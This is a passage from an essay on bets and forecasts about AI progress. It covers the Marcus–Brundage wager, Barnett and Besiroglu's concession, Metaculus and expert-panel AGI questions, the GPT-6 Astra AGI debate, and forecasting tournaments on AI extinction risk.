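If *p* is the probability that AI manages eight of the ten tasks, Brundage breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of about 91%. Even if the seven tasks without a prize standard were certain, he would need about a 55% chance on each of the other three, assuming they were independent, to have a 91% chance that AI manages at least one. If the three tended to succeed or fail together, he would need a higher chance on each.

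The same odds are almost no evidence of what Marcus believed. He comes out ahead on average as long as there is more than a 9% chance that AI falls short, so someone who thought AI was 85% likely to do eight of the tasks could sensibly have taken his side. Marcus and Brundage later added a note that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

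Both men have also pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins, so charities will receive $22,000 and the winner chooses where all of it goes. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning would gain him $400. He would still need a 91% chance of winning to break even, but his stake would be four-fifths smaller, and it would be zero if he valued both charities equally. Marcus and Brundage wrote that the purpose was to contribute to public discussion, so the stake is mostly reputation, and Brundage has more of it at risk.

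### A bet set far from the dispute

Besiroglu and others objected that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. Scott Alexander agreed in January 2025, in a comment preserved on *Miles Brundage*, a page in an archive of his blog. He took Marcus's public position to be that current AI is largely hype and does nothing resembling thought, whereas the terms concern Nobel-calibre discoveries and Pulitzer-calibre books. Alexander did not blame Marcus for taking the best terms he could find.

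Alexander worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but not quite manage the book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. He thought most people would put that outcome at about the 95th percentile of fast progress. Under the bet's rules, though, Brundage could still win without the book. The discovery and the seven tasks that have no prize standard would give him the eight he needs, even if AI failed at both the books and the screenplays.

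The objection is stronger if AI produces no prize-level work. An AI could follow films and novels, learn new games, write sound legal briefs and bug-free programs, and formalise proofs. Marcus would still win by one task, though few people who had called AI mostly hype would feel vindicated.

Marcus's own forecasts are much closer to the everyday faults of current systems. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists several, including that pure language models will still invent facts and make stupid errors in 2029, and that human experts will far outclass AI in plenty of jobs. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, a critic's answer to an editorial Marcus wrote for the *New York Times*, is likewise about whether progress has slowed and whether AGI could be years away, and barely discusses whether an AI could win a Pulitzer prize.

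Marcus could also lose the bet while being right about how to build AI. He has long favoured hybrids of neural networks and older, rule-based methods, and his forecast about errors allows that other designs may do better than pure language models. The terms, like those of Alexander's image bet, do not mention method. If a hybrid did eight of the tasks, Marcus would owe $2,000 for a result that supported his view.

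Neither Marcus nor Brundage seems to have answered Alexander directly. Their added note comes closest, describing the bet as a trackable test of views that Brundage had already stated, which is a fair defence of the terms. The tasks come from two earlier essays in which Marcus proposed bets to people who thought AGI was close. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered another bet. An investor then offered to raise it to $10 million, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Prize-calibre tasks are a reasonable test of a claim like Musk's.

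The tasks are also a reasonable test of Brundage's forecast. According to Jessica Taylor's yearly review of forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, he expected in 2025 that "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" would exist by the end of 2027. If he loses the bet, his confidence was misplaced. But his loss would do very little to support Marcus's account of what current systems lack, though many onlookers will probably treat it as support.

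A bet on only the six ordinary and expert tasks, at roughly even odds, would have matched the dispute much more closely. Marcus complains most about AI making things up, and three of the six tasks require it not to. Brundage would presumably have been happy with those terms. It is less clear whether Marcus would have accepted them, but readers would have learned from his answer what he thinks AI will still be unable to do in three years.

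### Leaving it to the judges

Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the judges, who may consult anyone, take months to decide, and rule on whether the successful systems are general enough. The judges must decide whether a task was technically feasible by the end of 2027 with modest resources, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. An AI need not actually have done the task, so Brundage won't lose just because nobody saw a commercial reason to build, say, a system that writes obituaries.

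The feasibility rule helps much less with the prize-level tasks. Judges can run a test on legal briefs after the deadline, but they can't assess a scientific discovery that nobody has made. Scientists often need years to see whether a discovery has changed their field, and the panel will have months. Surge's raters could not agree even on whether a llama had a bell on its tail, a far simpler question than whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

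Daniel Litt, a mathematician, raised concerns about the original wording of the mathematics task, which required an AI to convert arbitrary proofs, and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. The revised version is more exact. It uses only proofs that rely on results in existing libraries of formal mathematics or that need limited extra reading. An AI would have to convert 20 papers from different areas and get all 20 right.

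This is clearer, but 20 out of 20 is a harsh standard. A system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would have only about a 36% chance of a perfect score, and one that succeeded on 99% would have about an 82% chance. The judges have the final say and could forgive a single failure, so a forecaster also has to guess whether they would.

### Where the ten tasks stand

Marcus predicted at the start of 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. In September, traders on Manifold still gave a 28% chance to an AI solving more than four. Taylor marked Marcus's prediction correct at the end of the year. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not four of the tasks. Marcus gave a similar count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, and doubted whether any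 system had solved even one.

Both verdicts are from before the models of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a check of all ten tasks since. For a few of them there is some indirect evidence:

- **Novels.** This is the task Taylor probably had in mind. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AI managing it before 2030 at 99%.
- **Long original writing.** *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of one forecaster's predictions, considers whether AI could make an original text adventure as good as one of the best, with ten hours of play, from a one-paragraph prompt. The forecaster consulted Sol and Fable, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both thought that AI clearly could not do this yet. Two chatbots' opinions are soft evidence, and a game is not a book, but the difficulty of sustaining quality over a long work is similar.
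- **Scientific discovery.** In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and got a solution from the company's model in twelve hours. That is impressive if accurate, but it comes from the company, and solving a problem is a long way from shifting a paradigm.
- **Proofs.** Metaculus forecasters gave 90% for this before 2030, also in January 2025.

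Nobody outside the bet appears to have judged, on its terms, whether AI can do the tasks involving films, obituaries, video games, legal briefs and long programs. Some of these tasks may already count as feasible, since the judges will consider what was feasible even if nobody had demonstrated it.

In the most recent available forecast for the whole bet, also from January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. At those odds, a fair bet against Brundage's $20,000 would have required about $98,000 from Marcus, who put up $2,000. The same forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. They expected AI to manage the easier tasks, so their doubts were about whether it would complete eight in three years.

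That forecast is old enough to be misleading. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and AI experts had both expected too little progress. Brundage's chances may now be better than 17%. But general progress helps him only if it extends to prize-level work, and he has little more than a year left.

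Marcus has not softened his view. He wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and in a talk he posted in March 2026 he called language models "deeply flawed imitators". Brundage does not seem to have published his own count of the tasks or withdrawn his forecast for 2027.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven events

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a LessWrong post whose author saw a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. The two called this claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

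Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven events and bet that no more than one of them would occur. People could take the other side at even odds, with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at 3 to 1 in the pair's favour, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. One reader, Tomás B., staked $500 against their $500 on the earlier deadline. Another, Nathan Helm-Burger, staked $1,500 against their $500 on the later one.

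Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if two of the events happened, so their bet was much riskier than the odds of any single event suggested. If each event had only a one-in-four chance and the events were independent, the chance of at most one happening, and so of their winning, would be about 44%. Brundage is in the opposite position, since he loses if AI fails at more than two of the tasks.

Barnett reviewed the seven conditions in March 2023. The table gives his later opinion of each and how it turned out. For the benchmarks and the two physical conditions, the outcomes in the last column come from a LessWrong commenter who looked back about three years after the offer and gave no scores.

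| Event | Barnett in 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Guessing gets 25%, and scores were already rising fast | Met, on the commenter's count |
| A training run that uses over 10³⁰ calculations or costs $1 billion | The existing trend would reach it | Neither side made the estimate the terms required |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Met, on the commenter's count |
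| Over 80% at the first attempt on the hardest problems in APPS, a coding test | Wrong programs could pass | Met, on the commenter's count |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed | Still thought he was right | Not met |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | 100,000 miles is not very far | Not met |

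Barnett and Besiroglu had used Christiano's olympiad terms but explicitly dropped the requirement for an open-source system, which avoided the wording that caught out traders on Polymarket. Together with the gold medal, any one of the three benchmark results would have been enough to lose them the 2026 bet. They could still have disputed the MATH result, because the terms excluded models trained on the test questions, and in 2024 a reader posted a paper offering evidence that this had happened. Another reader was unconvinced, because the researchers had changed the numbers in the problems, which can make them harder for people too.

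### Objections to the seven events

One commenter could agree with the original post and still refuse the bet, because the post put the probability of dangerous AI above 30%, while taking the 2030 side required at least 75% confidence that two of the events would occur. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so someone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. He couldn't see how AGI could be imminent when robots were unable to wash dishes.

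The LessWrong author had retracted the original post by then, but answered this point. The author was worried about an AI that is superb at writing software but has only an ordinary grasp of the physical world, and such an AI would not need to drive or load a dishwasher. Only the MMLU and APPS events seemed likely in that scenario. Barnett had chosen mostly benchmarks because he thought people who expected a sudden takeoff and people who expected a gradual one could both accept them. As a result, the events did not measure either side's main claim. Barnett thought there was a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI changing the economy.

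Barnett's odds, like Marcus's, were a poor guide to what he expected. Soon after making the bets, he said he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 one, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Meanwhile, some readers had concluded from the offer that he and Besiroglu secretly believed in short timelines.

Critics also complained that the offer contained no arguments. Barnett answered that he had meant it only as a bet, and that people would make fewer bets if each one required hours of written reasoning. He was probably right about that, but without arguments readers had to guess why he thought the events unlikely, and it turned out that he had not looked closely at several of them.

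### Conceding early

In June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and read them properly for the first time. Many were so simple that a calculator program could solve them, and the earlier record belonged to a small, old model. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even points, so he no longer expected to profit from either bet.

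Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, although on a strict reading none of the seven events had clearly happened. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required over 80% in every subject, and Barnett doubted that it had managed that. He did not want people to spend years declaring victory early, and he thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December. One of the winners accepted the early payment but reserved the right to return it if events unexpectedly turned in the losers' favour.

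Barnett explained on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines had been too long and that he had not noticed he would lose if past trends simply continued. In his longer retrospective, he was surprised that so few people had accepted the bet. A reader wondered whether this showed a difference between what people on LessWrong believed and what they said. Barnett's kinder explanation was that hardly anyone had looked at the benchmarks, and his own mistakes were evidence for it.

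This case is some evidence that a bet can change someone's mind without stated reasons. Barnett had given none, yet in *Updating my AI timelines*, written in December 2022, he brought his median date for transformative AI forward from around 2070 to 2047. The bet made him examine MATH, but he said this moved his AGI date by only a few years. His main reasons for the larger change were that using ChatGPT had convinced him language models could reason better than he had thought, that a forecasting model he built gave a median of 2037, and that he had underestimated how far companies could scale up their spending.

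Both men later argued or bet on the other side. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett defends shorter timelines against a colleague and expects 5% US growth in ten to fifteen years. In 2025, Besiroglu bet Litt that within five years AI would be able to write, for $100,000 or less each, number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He got odds of 3 to 1 in his favour, so he needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Like Brundage's bet, this one sets a prize-level standard, but it covers only one task, limits the price and gives the optimist favourable odds.

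Barnett's remaining disagreement with people who expect rapid change is about the economy, and a bet made in August 2026 tests this directly. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and one other bettor win. The stakes are $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance of such growth. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a slump cannot decide the bet.

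A bet on a single official growth statistic leaves far less to judges' discretion than a bet on Pulitzer-calibre books, and benchmarks that turn out to be easy cannot decide the result. But the bettors may have to wait seven years, and Barnett said in 2022 that he thought AI could be highly capable and dangerous well before it sped up growth. The LessWrong post that provoked his offer was about danger, so neither his seven events nor a growth figure would have settled whether the post was right.

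## Questions and markets on when general AI will arrive

Barnett and Besiroglu had to find individual opponents for their bet, but anyone can answer a question on a forecasting platform. About 1,800 people have forecast on Metaculus when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. The site publishes the median, the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance.

Some readers have mistaken this date for the arrival of human-level AI. When the median stood at January 2026, The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported it as a forecast of human-like AI. Metaculus's earlier title for the question, which lacked the word "weakly", had made this mistake easier.

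### Four tests for one system

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets four tests that a typical college graduate could easily pass. A single system has to pass all four and be able to explain what it is doing, which rules out a bundle of separate programs.

| Test | What the system has to do | What has to happen before it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test (judges chat by text and try to tell the machine from a person) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Someone has to recruit judges and run a contest |
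| Common sense | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Anyone can run a published data set |
| School mathematics | Match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Anyone can run the exam, but only the developer knows the training data |
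| Video game | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Someone has to set up and record the run |

The conversation and video game tests both depend on someone organising them. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, last ran in 2019, and companies have little commercial reason to revive it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which a judge tries to catch the machine out. A judge could also easily identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something rude that a person would supply and the chatbot would refuse.

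Current models would do very well on the mathematics test, but they have trained on a large part of the internet. That presumably includes more than ten SAT papers, so a strict reader could disqualify all these models.

In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, counted the Atari game as the only requirement of the Metaculus question still unmet. He must have applied the Turing test requirement loosely, since nobody seems to have run a contest on the required terms. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem in their bet by letting the judges ask whether a task was feasible, whereas the Metaculus question requires a system that someone has built, tested and announced.

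### Why the date has hardly moved

The median was 2050 in early 2020, and according to The Decoder it later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Since then it has stayed within a narrow range. The table gives the medians in saved copies of the site for this question and two related ones. One is about "general" AI, which also has to manage a complex manual task. The other is about the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence.

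| Copy | Weakly general AI | General AI | Months from weakly general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | 42 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | no figure | no figure |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 33 |
| 2026, one copy | August 2028 | October 2032 | no figure |
| 2026, another copy | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28 |

AI systems improved greatly over this period, yet the date in the first column has either stayed about the same since February 2025 or moved ten months later.

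Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 28 December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. When 2025 ended without it, that first 25% had to move to later dates. The new median became the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%, which falls somewhere in 2028. So a forecaster who had learned only that weakly general AI did not arrive in 2025 should have moved their median from May 2027 to 2028. The August 2028 figure is therefore not a sign of growing pessimism, and the September 2027 figure means that forecasters had become more hopeful.

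The other columns support this. Between October 2025 and the 2026 copies, the date for general AI moved eight months to two and a half years earlier, and the expected wait for superintelligence has shrunk by a third since February 2025. The comparison is loose because different groups of people answer each question. But forecasters seem to have responded to progress in AI, and the date for weakly general AI seems to have stayed the same because what remains is mostly staging the tests.

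Forecasters' published reasons are mostly poor. Metaculus lets its users propose "key factors" and vote on them. In October 2025, the factor with the most votes was a Chinese war over Taiwan, and the second was a joke about an AI becoming an art student in Vienna. Among the serious entries, one on how reliably AI agents complete long chains of steps had a single vote, and those on chip exports and contracts for computing power had none. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave a better reason for betting on No, citing the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement and the rule about a single system. These are good grounds for expecting a late date, but they concern the question's wording.

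I would not have to be a sceptic about AI to forecast 2030 on this question.

Someone who expects very rapid progress could do so too, if they doubted that any company would bother with a chatbot contest and an old video game. If a company ran both tests next spring, the question might resolve within weeks even though no system had become more capable.

### Asking a panel whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a question that relies on the panellists' judgement instead of a list of tests. In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they will do so.

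The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

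The year 2050 is easy to misquote, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40% chance by 2050 and about 20% by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2057. (This combines the medians of separate answers, so it is a rough guide to what any one expert thinks.)

In the same survey, experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, well above the 20% for agreed AGI at nearly the same date. They evidently think AI could transform the world before most of them would say it meets the definition of AGI, so 2050 is a poor guide to when they expect large effects.

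A panel has advantages over a checklist. Its members can consider everything AI has done by the time they vote, so nobody has to guess in 2020 which tests will still matter in 2030, and the result doesn't have to wait for someone to run a particular Atari game. Barnett's benchmarks turned out to be easier than he thought, which would have been less of a problem if a panel had been able to discount them.

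The drawback is that forecasters have to predict other people's opinions. Two panellists who agree completely about the future of AI may give different years because they disagree about how strictly their colleagues will read the definition. Read literally, the definition is extremely demanding. If AI had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each of 300 occupations, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 5% chance of meeting it in all of them. Panellists would probably overlook a few occupations where AI fell short, but nobody knows how many. The institute's footnote describes the definition differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks.

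It is also unclear who will vote. The institute introduced the panel as a three-year survey, but the question runs until 2100. Even if someone keeps the panel going, its members in 2050 will be different people, chosen by rules that don't exist yet.

Questions of this type are also easy to misreport. After the panel's launch, readers noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute had misdescribed a question about how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, and the institute corrected its report. Suppose a panellist is certain that 30% of the panel will eventually choose a "rapid progress" scenario and 70% a slower one. The 30% is a predicted share of votes, not the panellist's probability of rapid progress.

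Manifold's question about weak AGI also relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Relying on a single named person is simpler than polling a group, but it makes the problem of bias worse. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which one question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this about a 1% chance by 2030.

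### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI already existed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

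Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, as did Amodei when he forecast how much code AI would write.

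The claim is hard to check because Huang did not say what he meant. When he also said earlier in the year that AGI existed, he meant an AI agent able to create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, test or threshold for Astra.

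Several definitions were available, and they give different answers.

| Definition of AGI | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks, 41.4% on a test of multi-step workflows | Not shown, since the tests cover a small part of human work |
| ARC Prize: a system able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar games | ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI |
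| Marcus's ten points | Marcus's own count | Meets one or two |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's definition | No test of every non-physical occupation | Not shown |
| Metaculus' four tests for weakly general AI | No published Turing contest or Atari run | Not met on a strict reading |

The office and workflow scores come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, which adds that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. OpenAI's GDPval, which tests economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, is probably the closest thing the company has to a test of its charter's definition of AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch.

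ARC Prize, a non-profit that writes tests of general intelligence, handled the question best. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because Astra was tested with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, which uses OpenAI's own features, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

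The fairer score depends on the comparison. Comparisons between models from different companies should use the same harness. But people remember what they have just tried, so the 99.9% seems better for comparing Astra with a human player. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

ARC Prize had also said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to this afterwards. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could solve the games.

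Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Marcus's complaint that declaring victory without a definition "simply muddies the waters". But in a first reaction, quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called Astra apparently a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated because Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. The two sides therefore agree on much of what Astra can do but disagree about whether to call it AGI.

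Some of the disagreement would remain even with a shared definition. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026), written before Astra, argues that different mechanisms can give the same output, a point Marcus had made about image generators and the essay extends to intelligence in general. Its example is pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, without any sign of abstract thought. If this argument holds generally, no test of a system's outputs could prove AGI. But the essay also names flexibility, generality and reliability as the missing properties, and tests can measure all three. It sets no pass mark for any of them, so it leaves the question about as open as Huang did.

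DeBoer would have said that AGI is a bad subject for a bet because people can keep redefining it, and the September dispute supports this view. But the dispute also counts against his own rule, since a claim about the present was no easier to settle than a forecast. Testing Astra would easily have settled a dispute over whether it can finish a given set of office tasks without help.

Asking what a company *claims* does not solve the problem either. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days that GPT-5 was AGI, and resolved the question as No. The same question about Astra would have needed a rule on whether a president's personal opinion counts as the company's claim.

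Money between OpenAI and Microsoft once depended on the definition of AGI. Tech Trenches, relying on press reports, writes that their 2023 contract tied AGI to systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. An accountant can check profit, but it has little to do with intelligence. In April 2026, the companies changed the deal so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on its technical progress.

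### What real money adds, and what it costs to wait

Real-money markets, unlike Metaculus and the play-money markets, let people profit by correcting a wrong price, and a larger error makes more research worth paying for. This works well for an election next month, but a contract on AGI has a vaguer criterion and may tie up the buyer's money for years.

Suppose a contract pays $1 in two years if an event happens, the true chance is 95%, and a savings account pays 5% a year. A dollar in the account grows to 1.05² = $1.1025 in two years, so the contract is worth 0.95 / 1.1025, or about 86 cents, today. Someone who reads that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by about nine percentage points.

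The price can also settle above 86 cents. The opposite contract, No, pays $1 if the event does not happen, and is worth 0.05 / 1.1025, or about 4.5 cents. A trader who knows the true chance gains by buying Yes only when it costs less than 86 cents, and by buying No only when Yes costs more than 95.5 cents. Between those prices, the savings account earns more on average than either contract. The table shows this range for other contracts at the same interest rate.

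| Contract | True chance | Value of a Yes contract | Yes prices that nobody gains by correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due in 2 years | 95% | 86 cents | 86 to 95 cents |
| Due in 2 years | 1% | 0.9 cents | 1 to 10 cents |
| Due in 24 years | 50% | 16 cents | 16 to 84 cents |

The middle row shows why long shots can stay too expensive. If enthusiasts push a 1% chance up to 8 cents, a sceptic can buy No at 92 cents and collect 99 cents on average two years later. On a stake of $500, that is a gain of about $38, less than the $51 the savings account would have paid. So the sceptic doesn't bet, the price stays at 8 cents, and newspapers can report an 8% chance. The last row is roughly the case of AGI by 2050, where the price would give almost no information about the probability.

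The calculation assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end. They can sell earlier if news moves the price, and a platform can pay interest on the money in open contracts, which removes most of the problem. Neither helps much if traders can't agree on which news counts, as happened after Astra's release.

When a market has few traders, its price can also largely reflect one person's opinion, as happened for a time on Manifold's olympiad market after one person moved it from 58% to 40%. Traders have less reason to research such a market, because anyone who finds an error can buy only a few contracts before the price moves.

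Contracts on when a laboratory will release a model have the opposite problem, since some potential traders know the answer. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, and its staff could have known this before the public did. Their trades would have made the price more accurate, much as Hanson's imaginary laboratory did by betting on its own unpublished result. But outsiders would have lost money to them, and outsiders who expect such losses will stop trading. An employee may also be able to influence the release date, and a few executives could decide the outcome of a contract on whether OpenAI claims to have reached AGI.

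### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) compared prices with outcomes in a large collection of markets. Prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline but biased when it was further away, as the lock-up calculation would lead one to expect.

Surveys provide better evidence on AI than markets do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. This is some reason not to prefer one group's AGI dates to the other's. It is weaker evidence about the dates themselves, because the questions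 had run for about three years at most and covered much more than AI. Todd's comparison, which was specifically about AI, found that both kinds of forecaster had expected too little progress.

The tournament's longest-range questions would resolve too late to be used for scoring, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Like the panel question on AGI, this gives people a reason to think carefully about their colleagues' answers, which may all be wrong.

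Metaculus's record on weakly general AI is a single question that has not yet resolved. Two of its past median forecasts, October 2025 and January 2026, have already gone by. AI improved very fast in that time, and the question's unmet conditions include a contest that nobody has held, so the missed dates don't show that forecasters overestimated the pace of improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its panel to predict benchmark scores at the end of the current year, and those forecasts can be checked within months.

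## Forecasts of catastrophe: a structured debate and a bet paid in advance

The usual ways of settling a forecast fail when the forecast is that AI will destroy humanity. If it comes true, the people who predicted it will not be around to say so, and until then anyone who doubts them can say that nothing has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make progress, first by paying forecasters to persuade each other and then by asking two opposed groups to find an earlier event that would change their minds. Caplan's way of betting on the question is to pay his opponent at the start.

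### Paying for persuasion

Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament went through four stages of discussion over four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had a financial motive to share good arguments about AI and to listen to other people's.

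In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander describes a plan for teams competing for prizes to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and converge on good estimates. They did not converge, and at the end the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

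Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before. He doubted that even a clever person could absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. The institute designed its next study partly to test whether he was right.

### Eight weeks on one question

This study ran in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

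The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament; nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the members of the concerned group. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups is not evidence of how common either view is.

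Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A panel of the funder's researchers would decide whether AI was the cause. The question is precisely worded, but nobody could rule that the event had happened, because extinction would leave nobody to serve on the panel and a collapse would take a million years to confirm.

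The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while the concerned group spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
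| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

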